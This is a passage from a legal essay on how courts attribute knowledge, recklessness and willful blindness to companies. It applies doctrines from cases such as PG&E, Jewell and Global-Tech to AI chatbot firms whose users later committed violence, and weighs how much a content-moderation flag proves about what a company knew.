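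Intent was also easier for Dalton to find. Because the statute concerned conduct that is not wrong in itself, he held that "willfully" required only plain indifference to the regulation, not an evil purpose.

### PG&E and the San Bruno explosion

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal prosecutors charged the utility with willfully breaking pipeline safety rules, for example by keeping poor records and failing to assess threats to its lines, and with obstructing the investigation. They did not charge it with killing anyone, and they charged no employees.

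The prosecutor had told the grand jury that it could charge PG&E based on the actions of all its employees, without identifying one guilty person. PG&E asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment. Its lawyer argued that collective knowledge could not show specific intent, according to Courthouse News.

Henderson refused in December 2015. As Crudo and Schalkwyk describe the ruling, PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, so its failure could be willful if its employees' knowledge showed that it was failing in that duty. A few months later another judge in the same court cited this ruling when he rejected a similar challenge by FedEx. Both companies had argued that prosecutors needed at least one employee with a guilty intention.

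These were only pretrial rulings, and PG&E faced a difficult test because judges rarely dismiss an indictment over a mistake in what prosecutors told the grand jury. Henderson also stressed that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to combine innocent pieces of information.

The judge's instructions to the trial jury in 2016 were different, but accounts of them conflict. Covington, which cites the instruction by number, reports that jurors could find PG&E willful only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, a few weeks after the verdict, that jurors could base knowledge on what employees knew collectively, and willfulness on the company's legal duty. He called it the first case in decades in which a company was convicted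 of a knowing and willful crime through collective intent. Covington's account is more specific and probably right about willfulness, in which case the conviction is not an example of collective intent.

Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the jury deliberated for seven days and convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the eleven pipeline counts, including one for deliberately not classifying a gas line as high risk. The largest possible fine was $3 million. According to the Department of Justice, Henderson also put the company on probation with an outside monitor and ordered it to perform 10,000 hours of community service and spend up to $3 million on advertisements telling the public about its crimes.

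### Why courts resist collective intent

Crudo and Schalkwyk argue that courts treat knowledge and intent differently because knowledge is a matter of quantity and intent is a matter of quality. One person's knowledge can be added to another's, but it's hard to see how several innocent intentions could add up to a guilty one.

In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York*, a 1990 criminal case, a Pennsylvania federal judge accepted that a bank knows what its employees collectively know, but he required evidence that at least one of them had intended to join the conspiracy. A New York judge had said much the same in a 1988 civil case, *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's*, writing that a company does not have a culpable state of mind if "no single employee" has it.

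Two federal appeals courts reached similar conclusions in civil cases under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for knowingly making false claims for government money. Covington quote both:

In *United States ex rel. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), the Fourth Circuit rejected "cobbling together" pieces of innocent knowledge to prove a guilty state of mind. But it also refused to let a company escape liability merely because the employee who signed a false certificate didn't know about the wrongdoing. Otherwise a company could protect itself by setting up an office that only signed certificates and keeping its staff uninformed.

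In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit went further. It refused to combine scraps of knowledge held by people who may never have been in contact, even though the False Claims Act requires only that a company act "knowingly," not that it intend to defraud. The court reasoned that combining them would punish the company for "a type of loose constructive knowledge." It left open that plaintiffs might be able to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a company's structure had prevented it from learning that its claims were false.

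Courts have not always been this careful. In a 1986 fraud case against a gas pipeline company, a Louisiana federal judge said he had to find an employee with the required intent. According to Crudo and Schalkwyk, he then found, without discussing any employee's intent, that the company had committed fraud because it was blind to obvious truths.

Solow thinks the Supreme Court rejected collective knowledge as early as *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement with false statements about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and its files contained stories that would have exposed the errors. The Court held that having the stories on file did not prove that the Times "knew" the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

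Solow reads too much into *Sullivan*, a libel case shaped by the First Amendment. The problem there was that nobody had checked the files, not that different employees each knew part of the truth. But the reasoning fits AI companies well, because an unread chat log on a server is much like an old newspaper story in a filing cabinet.

For homicide, the most important question is whether recklessness can be collective. A Massachusetts appeals court wrote in 2011 that collective knowledge is suitable for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness. Although recklessness is usually a less serious mental state than knowledge, it requires someone to recognize a risk and go ahead anyway, and that can't be divided among people who each saw only part of the risk.

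In 1997 the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld a college fraternity's conviction for recklessness based on what its members knew about underage drinking. The case is probably less helpful to prosecutors than it seems, because the members apparently already knew the relevant facts, so the court did not have to combine different people's partial knowledge to establish awareness of the risk.

### Justice Department policy

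The Justice Department has recently moved away from collective theories. In June 2025 it told prosecutors who enforce the federal law against foreign bribery to focus on individuals' misconduct and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures." Matthew Galeotti criticized "collective knowledge theories" in a speech the next day. That December, Galeotti and Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal settlement or conviction against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. Galeotti said there might be exceptions.

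As Covington points out, this may change little in court, because judges had rarely accepted the broadest theories. It could matter more in settlement talks, since companies often settle without any court deciding whether any one employee was guilty. Diamantis gives the example of Barclays, which admitted in 2010 to violating American sanctions. The judge could not believe that no individuals faced charges, and the prosecutor explained that the government could not prove a case against anyone beyond a reasonable doubt.

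Federal policy does not bind state prosecutors, who would bring most homicide charges. It can also change before the deadline for bringing a case passes.

### Should companies be judged as a whole?

People who defend collective knowledge think it would be unfair if a large company, which benefits from dividing up its work, could be treated as ignorant of what its staff knew because of that division. A small firm whose owner read every complaint would then be easier to convict than a company with a thousand employees.

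Solow replies that prosecutors don't need collective intent to pursue companies that deliberately keep their employees uninformed, because they can rely on the willful blindness of any employee who arranged things so that nobody would learn the truth. If no employee did this, he argues, collective intent comes close to making the company strictly liable for whatever its employees happen to know.

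For homicide, Solow seems to have the better argument. A company that fails to connect warnings held by different employees may deserve punishment, but prosecutors can charge that failure as negligence and let a jury decide how bad it was. If they use collective knowledge to charge it as recklessness, they treat a failure to notice the danger as a decision to ignore it.

Diamantis criticizes both existing rules. He argues that respondeat superior leads to convictions of companies like Sun-Diamond, which had been cheated by its own employee, and acquittals of companies with faults throughout. As an example of such an acquittal, he cites a ferry operator prosecuted in England after one of its ships sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no one person was sloppy enough to be guilty of manslaughter,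 so the company was acquitted. Diamantis treats this as a failure of respondeat superior, but English courts used the narrower identification doctrine, which attributes to a company only the mental states of the people who direct it. He thinks collective knowledge only makes the problems with respondeat superior worse.

Diamantis proposes that jurors infer a company's mental state much as they would a person's. Jurors can't see into a person's mind, so they look at what the defendant did and the circumstances, and infer the mental state that best explains the conduct. He cites cognitive science research suggesting that people already use the same mental processes to judge groups as they do to judge individuals.

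The proposal would handle the ferry company and Sun-Diamond much better than current law does. It might sometimes help an AI company, since jurors could weigh years of serious safety work against one reckless employee. But the research concerns how people judge companies, not whether they judge them accurately. When a jury infers what a person was thinking, the inference is either true or false, even if it's hard to tell which. It's less clear what would make the same inference about a company true. After a death, jurors who see all the warnings together in court may also conclude too easily that the company understood them.

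### Three employees and a delivery van

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company makes automatic braking software for delivery vans, and three of its employees each know something about a new version.

A *test engineer* has run 200 simulations of a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night, and the software missed the pedestrian in four. She thinks the simulator exaggerates the glare from wet roads, partly because she has never heard of a real van missing a pedestrian in these conditions.

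A complaints clerk has six reports from drivers trying out the new version, who say their van did not brake for someone in the rain. He assumes the sensors were dirty.

The *head of product* approves the new version for 20,000 vans. She has seen only a one-line summary of the tests, which says that the software passed. (The pass mark was 97 percent, and it scored 98.)

Two months later, one of the vans kills a pedestrian on a wet night.

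Under the Bank of New England instruction, which combines what employees know, the company knew that the software had missed pedestrians in simulations of wet nights, that drivers had reported similar failures on real roads, and that 20,000 vans were about to get the software. If a regulation made it a crime to knowingly fail to report a safety defect, this might well be enough to prove that the company had the required knowledge. The crime would be failing to report the defect, as in the bank's case, rather than causing the death.

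None of the three employees concluded that the software was likely to kill someone. The collective knowledge doctrine combines employees' true beliefs but leaves out their doubts and mistakes, so the company appears better informed than anyone who worked there.

A prosecutor could answer that the engineer and the clerk would have lost their doubts if they had talked. The engineer trusted the software partly because she knew of no failures on the road, and the clerk had six in his file, so a conversation would probably have alarmed them both. But what they would have realized is evidence of negligence, while reckless homicide requires that someone actually realized the danger.

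Even negligence can be hard to attribute to the company. The engineer should perhaps have asked about complaints, the clerk should have passed them on, and the head of product should have read more than one line. American law has not settled whether a court can add these lapses up to one gross failure by the company if each was minor.

The case is different if the clerk shows his file to the engineer, who emails the head of product that the vans may hit people in the rain. The head of product reads the email, thinks the engineer is probably right and goes ahead because customers are waiting. Prosecutors no longer need to combine what different employees knew, because one person recognized the risk and made the decision. She is probably senior enough for her knowledge to be attributed to the company even under the Model Penal Code.

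### When staff have read the conversations

The Tumbler Ridge case looks more like this second version. OpenAI confirms that human reviewers assessed the shooter's account in June 2025, so prosecutors would not need collective knowledge to show that somebody at the company knew roughly what she had written. They would still have to show what the people whose knowledge counts as the company's concluded from it.

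Suppose The Wall Street Journal is right that some employees saw her writing as a sign of real violence and urged the company to alert the police. Under respondeat superior their awareness could count as the company's, however junior they were. But those employees were trying to prevent a killing. If anyone committed a crime, it was whoever decided against calling the police, and that person may have sincerely disagreed with them. (Since the attack took place in British Columbia, Canadian prosecutors would use their own country's rules on whose knowledge counts.)

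Combining employees' knowledge doesn't work when they disagree. In the bank and trucking cases, what the employees knew was consistent. At OpenAI, one employee may have believed that the user was dangerous while another believed that she was fantasizing, and combining these beliefs produces a contradiction. The cases contain no principle for deciding which belief the company held.

The disagreement could still be useful evidence. Anyone who took part in the debate knew that some colleagues were frightened. A decision-maker who thought they were probably wrong but might be right was aware of a risk, and recklessness does not require certainty. The defense would reply that the risk seemed small, or too remote to justify reporting a user to the police. The argument would then be about how serious the danger looked to a few people in June 2025. Under a rule like the Model Penal Code's, their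 rank would also matter, which makes the dispute over Chris Lehane's role more important.

Adding employees' knowledge together might still matter if the reviewers divided up the conversations, so that one read about a fascination with violence and another read about a possible target. The review tickets should show whether they did. Even then, a group that debated the case at length had probably shared what it knew.

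If an employee came across the shooter's second account before the attack without realizing that it belonged to a banned user, prosecutors could also try to combine that employee's knowledge with what the original reviewers knew. There is no public evidence that any employee did.

In the Florida State case, prosecutors could combine what employees knew about ChatGPT's general weaknesses from test results and complaints about other users. That might show that OpenAI knew its product sometimes helped violent people, but it would not show that OpenAI knew about Phoenix Ikner unless an employee had read his conversations.

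## Proving that a company chose not to know

Sometimes somebody deliberately avoids finding out whether a product is dangerous, and as a result no employee knows that it is. American courts can treat this as knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness. The doctrine has some appeal for prosecutors of companies because a decision not to investigate often leaves a record. But courts developed it mostly for crimes like drug smuggling, and it fits homicide badly.

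### From a smuggler's car to a deep fryer

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States, and the car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know the drugs were there, but the jury also heard evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it so that he could deny responsibility if caught.

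The trial judge told jurors that they could convict Jewell of *knowingly* importing marijuana if his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court upheld his conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being certain of them, and that drug couriers would otherwise use deliberate ignorance to escape conviction.

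The majority relied on the Model Penal Code's high-probability rule. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals court judge, dissented because the trial judge had not told jurors that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, or that they had to acquit him if he actually believed it contained none. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may deliberately carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs.

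Simons points out in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (2022) that the Code's rule does not require the person to have avoided learning the fact. The Supreme Court's test, from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), requires both that the person believed the fact was highly probable and that they deliberately avoided learning it.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case about patents. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to an American firm. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that the design was a copy, and he missed the French company's patent. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, available on FindLaw, upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. Drawing on federal criminal cases, Alito gave two requirements for willful blindness:

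1. The defendant must personally believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again. He objected that the Court, without having heard from criminal defense lawyers, seemed to be endorsing the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

State courts can make their own rules. Simons cites Florida appeals court decisions that accept willful blindness, and notes that North Carolina rejects it.

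### What the two requirements exclude

Suppose the manager of the medicine chatbot reads the pharmacist's letter and thinks the chatbot probably confuses the two drugs. An engineer offers to check overnight. The manager says no because a bad result would have to go to the company's lawyers, and is therefore willfully blind to the defect.

If the manager had skimmed the letter and taken it for a complaint about spelling, turning down the engineer would be negligent at most. It would not meet the first requirement, which depends on what the manager believed, because the manager would not have seen the danger. A manager who thought there was a one in ten chance that the letter was right might be reckless, since the possible harm is so serious, but would not meet the requirement either, because one in ten is not a high probability.

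Now suppose the manager thinks the letter is probably right, nobody suggests a test, and the feature stays on. Leaving it on could also be reckless, but it doesn't meet the second requirement, because the manager has taken a risk without doing anything to avoid learning more about it.

Courts disagree about how both requirements apply in borderline cases. They almost never define "high probability." Simons is nearly certain that the Code's drafters meant more than 50 percent, but Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, thinks that someone who sees a 30 or 40 percent chance can be willfully ignorant. Alito's test seems to require an action, such as telling someone not to inquire, but the federal appeals court in Chicago has accepted a mere decision not to ask questions. The difference matters for executives because they can often stay ignorant just by never raising a subject.

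Courts also disagree about motive. A few federal appeals courts appear to require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, does not, though it requires more than the defendant having been "negligent, careless, or foolish."

### Why the doctrine does less in a homicide case

Willful blindness substitutes for knowledge of a *fact*, such as the presence of marijuana in a car or a defect in a chatbot. Simons says courts have not applied it to results, such as causing a death. So a court could treat the manager who refused the overnight test as knowing that the chatbot confused the drugs, but knowing about the confusion is not the same as knowing that a patient would die.

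A prosecutor who charges reckless homicide usually doesn't need the doctrine. If the manager thought the letter was probably right and realized that someone could die, the manager already knew of the risk. The refused test is still useful evidence. It suggests that the manager took the letter seriously, and it makes the risk harder to justify because checking would have been easy. It could even support the kind of murder charge that Marjorie Knoller faced over her dogs. That charge requires a more extreme disregard for life. Simons gives the example of an arsonist who turns off a video feed from the house she is about to burn because she doesn't want to know whether anyone is inside.

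Under an accomplice charge, an employee who strongly suspected an attack and refused to read the user's next message might count as knowing about the user's plan, because the plan is an existing fact. But Florida also requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, and Sarch argues that no form of culpable ignorance is enough by itself to treat someone as having acted with purpose.

The doctrine could matter most for lesser crimes that require knowledge, such as knowingly failing to report a safety defect or knowingly making a false statement to a regulator.

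### Is choosing not to know as bad as knowing?

Courts usually justify the willful blindness doctrine by saying that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. Sarch gives the example of the chief executive of an invented carmaker, who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to put the money toward the new headquarters, never to mention the matter again, and not to discuss it with engineers who might know the answer. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, it would be odd if he could defend himself by saying that he had only suspected it.

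Sarch defends the willful ignorance doctrine only in a narrower form than most courts use. As Agule explains in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch argues that someone who realizes a plan may harm others has a duty to look into the risk. A willfully ignorant person breaches that duty and then goes ahead anyway, and the two wrongs together can be as bad as acting with knowledge. They are not always that bad, because investigating may be difficult or there may be a good reason not to do it. Simons recounts Sarch's example of a drug company that decides not to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others who need it. Even if that decision is wrong, it is close enough to right that the company is less culpable than one that knew the drug would hurt those patients. AI companies could often make a similar argument about delaying a product.

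Other critics object to the legal fiction itself. Kennedy argued in *Jewell* that if a statute requires knowledge, judges can't substitute another state of mind just because it seems equally bad. *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, by Husak and Callender, develops this objection, which rests on the principle that courts may punish only what the law already forbids. Agule argues that if recklessness is a crime, the court can convict the defendant of that and impose a harsher sentence for the deliberate ignorance, and that if it isn't, the court is punishing someone for something the statute doesn't cover.

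This seems right, and it makes the doctrine easy to give up in homicide cases, where recklessness is usually a crime already. It is harder to give up for reporting offenses that punish only knowing violations, because without it a company could avoid liability by never running the test that would reveal a defect.

Simons accepts the moral argument but thinks the doctrine works badly in practice. He studied hundreds of recent cases and found that judges often fail to tell juries that recklessness is not enough. He also found that appeals courts frequently identify mistakes in the instructions but almost never reverse the conviction. He would prefer that courts stop using the doctrine until research shows that juries can apply it fairly. Companies have particular reason to worry, because jurors who know that a product killed someone may assume the company deliberately avoided every test it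 didn't run.

### Whose suspicion, and whose avoidance?

In *Global-Tech*, Alito treated Pentalpha's beliefs and those of its chief executive, John Sham, as interchangeable. He did not need to explain why, because Sham ran the company and had himself decided not to tell the lawyer about the copying. It would be just as easy to attribute the beliefs of the carmaker's chief executive to the carmaker.

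In a larger company, the person who suspects a danger may not be the one who prevents the investigation. Suppose an engineer thinks a chatbot is probably helping some users plan attacks, and an executive who has never heard of the problem cancels the engineer's testing project to save money. Neither of them avoided confirming a suspicion of their own. Combining the engineer's suspicion with the executive's decision would repeat the mistake of collective intent, because it would treat a budget cut as an attempt to avoid the truth.

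For the same reason, it is not enough to show that no one had all the facts because the company separated its teams. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes companies that divide up duties so that no one employee has the guilty knowledge. But companies also have ordinary reasons to keep teams apart. A chatbot company may stop its engineers from reading users' conversations to protect privacy, and may limit who sees its safety research because the research could help criminals. A prosecutor would need to show that someone suspected a particular danger and kept the teams apart to avoid confirming it.

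If an employee was willfully blind, the effect on the company's liability depends on the rule for attributing knowledge. A middle manager's willful blindness can count as the company's under respondeat superior, but the manager would probably be too junior under the Model Penal Code's rule for serious crimes. Sarch proposes letting courts treat a company as having the missing knowledge when employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant. That would matter most in states that follow the Code, where a manager could otherwise protect the company by keeping bad news from executives.

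Many companies stay ignorant without anyone deciding that they should. A safety team may postpone the same test every quarter because something more urgent has come up. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that the law needs a new principle for people who recklessly let their ignorance continue, and has proposed that doing so repeatedly could sometimes count as knowledge. Agule's objection to this theory applies especially well to such companies. Agule imagines a version of Jewell who can't check the car and drives more than 100 kilometers to the border, thinking several times that it probably contains drugs. He is very reckless, but it seems wrong to convict him of knowing what was in the car. A company that keeps postponing a test may likewise deserve a severe penalty for recklessness, but it does not know what the test would have shown.

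### Knowing about users in general and suspecting one of them

OpenAI surely knows that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will commit violent crimes. Two civil cases about online platforms help explain why knowing this is different from being willfully blind to a particular user's plans.

*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) concerned counterfeit Tiffany jewelry that sellers had listed on eBay. Tiffany had bought silver jewelry on the site as a test and found that about three quarters of it was fake. The trial judge thought the test was flawed but found that eBay knew in general about the counterfeiting. The federal appeals court in New York held that this general knowledge was not enough to make eBay liable. Tiffany had to show that eBay knew, or had reason to know, which particular listings were fake, and eBay generally removed the listings Tiffany reported. But the court added that a company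 with reason to suspect its users may not deliberately avoid learning of particular violations.

The same court decided *Viacom v. YouTube* in 2012. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, had sued over thousands of clips from its programs that users had uploaded. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material, but the court held that this estimate did not show that YouTube knew of particular infringing clips. The court gave more weight to emails in which YouTube's founders discussed whether to leave specific videos up. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether YouTube had known of, or been willfully blind to, any of the clips in the lawsuit. The judge again ruled for YouTube, and the companies settled in 2014.

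These cases concerned trademarks and copyright, and the copyright statute expressly says that platforms don't have to monitor their users to qualify for its protection. Neither case limits what a criminal court can do about a death. Still, the distinction makes sense for any charge that depends on a particular user. An employee is willfully blind to an attack only if they think it highly probable that the particular user is planning one and then avoid finding out.

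General knowledge matters more if the charge is about the product. The owner of a rotten bridge can be reckless without knowing which driver will fall through it. Similarly, prosecutors who charged a company with recklessly releasing a chatbot would have to show that someone recognized a serious risk to life, but not that anyone knew of the eventual killer.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff looked at the shooter's first account, so willful blindness is a more natural theory for her second account. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI thought she had probably come back and chose not to check, and no such evidence is public.

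### Four business decisions

Each of the following four hypothetical decisions could be ordinary management or a deliberate choice not to know. In each case, a company has software that scores chatbot conversations from 0 to 100 for signs of planned violence, and a user later kills someone.

Suppose the company tries out the scoring software for a month, and an executive switches it off after it flags 4,000 conversations and alarms the safety team. The innocent explanation is that the software was inaccurate and would have given reviewers too many horror stories and angry jokes to read. A prosecutor should therefore find out whether anyone read a sample. If reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and thought 60 were serious, and the executive replied that the company would be better off without such a list, the decision looks like deliberate avoidance. It would look worse if nobody tried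 to replace the software.

YouTube did something similar on a smaller scale. In a 2005 email that Viacom used as evidence, one of its founders asked to remove a link that let users flag videos as copyrighted, because YouTube could be liable if it received complaints and left the videos up. Jurors would probably judge such an email more harshly if the flags had been about planned killings.

Even so, the doctrine has limited reach here. The reviewers actually knew what they had read before the shutdown. If the killer first used the chatbot six months later, nobody suspected that person of anything, and switching off the software is better evidence that the company was reckless than that it chose not to know.

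**A review threshold raised to save money.** Human reviewers read every conversation that scores 70 or more. The company raises the threshold to 90, which halves the cost of reviewing. This is the weakest of the four cases for the prosecution, because every company has to leave some conversations unread. According to Simons, courts appear to require that the defendant acted *for the purpose of* staying ignorant, though Sarch notes that some decisions suggest it is enough to know that ignorance will follow. A manager who wants to save money, and accepts that reviewers will miss some things, does not have the purpose of staying ignorant.

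The company's own research could change this. If a study had found many credible threats among conversations scoring between 70 and 90, and the manager who raised the threshold had read it, that manager would probably be reckless. To prove willful blindness, the prosecutor would need further evidence, such as an order to stop even cheap spot checks of that range, or a message saying that the company would have to call the police if it kept reading those conversations. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* treats a refusal to run a cheap, reliable check as evidence of willful blindness, which is reasonable as long as the person who refused already suspected what the check would find.

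Suppose a company starts deleting chatbot conversations after 30 days, citing privacy. Many users would welcome this, and privacy laws often discourage companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The policy is easy to defend if it applies to all conversations, but it would be much harder to defend if the company kept ordinary ones for years to train its models and deleted only those its software had flagged as violent. The timing could also be revealing. If the company adopted the policy a week after a researcher asked for six months of flagged conversations to find out whether the chatbot was encouraging attacks, a prosecutor would want to know who had seen the request.

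Deleting the conversations after someone had read them would destroy evidence of what that person knew, but the person would still have known it. If the deletion was meant to obstruct a federal investigation, it could be a serious crime of its own.

**Reviewers told not to write down concerns.** A manager tells reviewers to raise worries about users by phone rather than in writing. This may have little to do with willful blindness, though it sounds like the most incriminating of the four decisions. The reviewers have read the conversations, and whoever answers the phone hears about them, so the instruction hides what people know rather than keeping them from knowing it. A prosecutor might use it to argue that the company had actual knowledge and was trying to conceal it.

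Instructions that limit what reviewers write down can also be innocent. A company might ask reviewers to record what a user wrote without adding amateur diagnoses, or to send legal questions straight to a lawyer.

An instruction to raise concerns by phone instead of email becomes deliberate avoidance if its purpose is to keep those concerns from reaching someone who suspects what they are. Evidence of this purpose might be that nobody answered the phone, that the rule covered threats of violence but not spam or fraud, or that reviewers got into trouble for emailing their concerns. The most damaging evidence would be a message from an executive who had heard that some users seemed likely to kill and asked the safety team to stop sending details.

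## What a single flagged conversation proves

After a killing, it may emerge that a company's software had flagged the killer's conversations months earlier. How much the flag proves about what the company knew depends on whether anyone reviewed it and how far it was escalated. It may have been only a number that nobody looked at, or it may have led a manager to call the police.

### From a score to a call to the police

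OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the automated tools it uses to look for violations, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. A classifier sorts text into categories such as violence or self-harm, and usually gives each message a confidence score for each category.

A score of 90 percent for violence normally means the software rates the message as very likely to be about violence, which would be correct for a scene from a thriller. It doesn't mean the user has a 90 percent chance of hurting someone. At this stage the company has the text and the score, but no one there is aware of either.

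If the score is high enough, the conversation may go into a queue for human review. Nobody knows what the conversation contains until a reviewer reads it, but someone at the company usually knows about the queue. A manager who learns that the queue has a three-week backlog, and that reviewers have found real threats in it before, is aware of a risk in how the company handles flags. That awareness might support a charge about how the company ran its service, but the manager still knows nothing about any particular user.

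Once a reviewer reads the conversation, someone at the company knows what the user wrote. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, refer it for more detailed review, or decide that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. Their decision is evidence of what they believed. A dismissal suggests that the reviewer saw no real danger, which helps the defense even if the reviewer was wrong. A referral suggests concern, though some reviewers refer anything they are unsure about.

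A ban is ambiguous evidence, because a user can break the rules by writing violent material that nobody takes for a plan. A prosecutor therefore needs to know the reason for the ban.

A referral to the police is the clearest evidence that someone at the company believed the danger was real. OpenAI gives a small number of higher-risk cases a further review and consults mental health and behavioral experts about difficult ones. It says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." But prosecutors will seldom want to charge a company that called the police, unless it also let its chatbot keep helping the user.

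### How often a flag is right

An example with invented figures shows why even a careful reviewer may doubt a flag. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning a killing. A classifier flags 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are planning a killing, is therefore about 0.09 percent. Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations and keep 72 of the real cases and 500 of the false ones, which raises the precision to about 12.6 percent.

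| Stage | Planning a killing | Not planning one | Share planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% (1 in 1,100) |
| After human review | 72 | 500 | about 12.6% (1 in 8) |

Although these reviewers reject 99.5 percent of the false alarms, seven out of eight people they still suspect are not planning to kill anyone, because so few people plan killings.

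*Knowledge that someone will die* requires practical certainty, and 12.6 percent is far below that. To reach even 99 percent precision, reviewers who kept the same 72 real cases would have to reject all 100,000 false alarms.

The Model Penal Code requires less for knowledge of an existing fact, such as a user's plan, because awareness of a high probability is enough. A prosecutor who charged the company as an accomplice would want to prove that it knew of the plan and had the intent that the charge requires. But 12.6 percent is below the 50 percent that Simons thinks the Code's drafters had in mind, and below the 30 or 40 percent that Sarch would accept.

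*Recklessness* requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the Code sets no numerical threshold. In 1963 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men who had played Russian roulette with a friend, a game in which each turn carries about a one in six chance of death. The 12.6 percent is the chance that the user is *planning* a killing. A one in eight chance of death sounds substantial, but if one planner in five goes through with it, the chance that the user will kill someone is about 2.5 percent.

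Whether that risk is justifiable depends on what the company could have done about it. Closing 572 accounts would inconvenience 500 harmless people, which seems a minor harm compared with letting 72 would-be killers keep using the chatbot's help. Sending the police to all 572 homes would harm the 500 much more. So a jury could reasonably find that a company was reckless in continuing to serve these users but not in failing to report them to the police.

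*Criminal negligence* doesn't require that anyone at the company was aware of the danger. Suppose the 100,000 flags are a year's worth and the company reads none of them. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people working full time. A company with a billion users would struggle to explain why it couldn't afford eight reviewers. Although the low precision of unread flags is a good answer to a claim that the company knew of the danger, it does little to excuse the company for not looking.

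These percentages are averages. A conversation that names a victim and a date deserves more alarm than most of the 572, and a reviewer who read it may have been convinced. If the reviewer was convinced and the plan was real, the reviewer knew of it in the legal sense, regardless of the percentages. Precision figures are still useful evidence of what an experienced reviewer, used to false alarms, probably thought.

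They also help correct for hindsight. Jurors at a trial would read one conversation knowing that its writer was a killer, and a defense lawyer would want them to read some of the 500 as well.

A real threat can look much like a false alarm before anyone is hurt. Brown, in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, points out that Phoenix Ikner also talked to ChatGPT about homework, exercise and dating, and that he may have asked his questions about guns, campus crowds and past shootings on separate occasions. That would make the danger harder to spot, but Brown's argument is weaker if, as Perry reports, Ikner asked several of those questions in the hours before the attack.

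### If nobody read the flag

Suppose the software flags a user, no reviewer opens the conversation, and the user kills someone. People who think the company should count as having known can point out that it built the software to detect danger. If an employee had read the same messages, that employee's awareness could have counted as the company's under respondeat superior. It seems unfair that a company could avoid this knowledge by giving the employee's job to a machine.

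This view has some philosophical support. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook for addresses believes what is written there even before he looks it up. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* describes how legal scholars have applied this idea to companies, treating servers, databases and algorithms as parts of a company's mind.

But the notebook counts as part of the man's mind because he consults it and acts on what he finds. A flag that nobody opens doesn't guide what the company does. The argument is stronger when the flag has some effect, for example by making the software suspend an account.

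The case against treating the flag as corporate knowledge is that knowledge means awareness, and nobody was aware of the flag. Storing information is not the same as being aware of it. The Supreme Court reasoned in much this way about the old stories in The New York Times's files. A clearer example is Uber's test car, whose sensors registered Elaine Herzberg about six seconds before the car hit her. It would be strange to say that Uber therefore knew she was in the road. Respondeat superior doesn't attribute knowledge to the company either, because software is not an employee and has no mental state that the law recognizes.

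The case against seems clearly to describe current American law better. The fairness argument is a good reason to punish a company for ignoring its own warnings, but negligence already allows that, and so does recklessness if a manager knew that dangerous flags were going unread.

The dispute may also matter less than it seems. Even if a court treated the flag as the company's own belief, the company in the invented example would believe there was about a 1 in 1,100 chance that the user was planning a killing. The dispute would matter more for a tool that is rarely wrong. Software that matches files to known illegal images, for example, is unlikely to make a mistake, so counting unread matches as knowledge could make companies guilty of crimes when they otherwise would not be.

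### Perrier's measure

Elija Perrier, the author of *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes judging a company's knowledge by how cheaply and reliably it can retrieve a fact. The formula is

score = [1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*r*)] × (1 − *e*)

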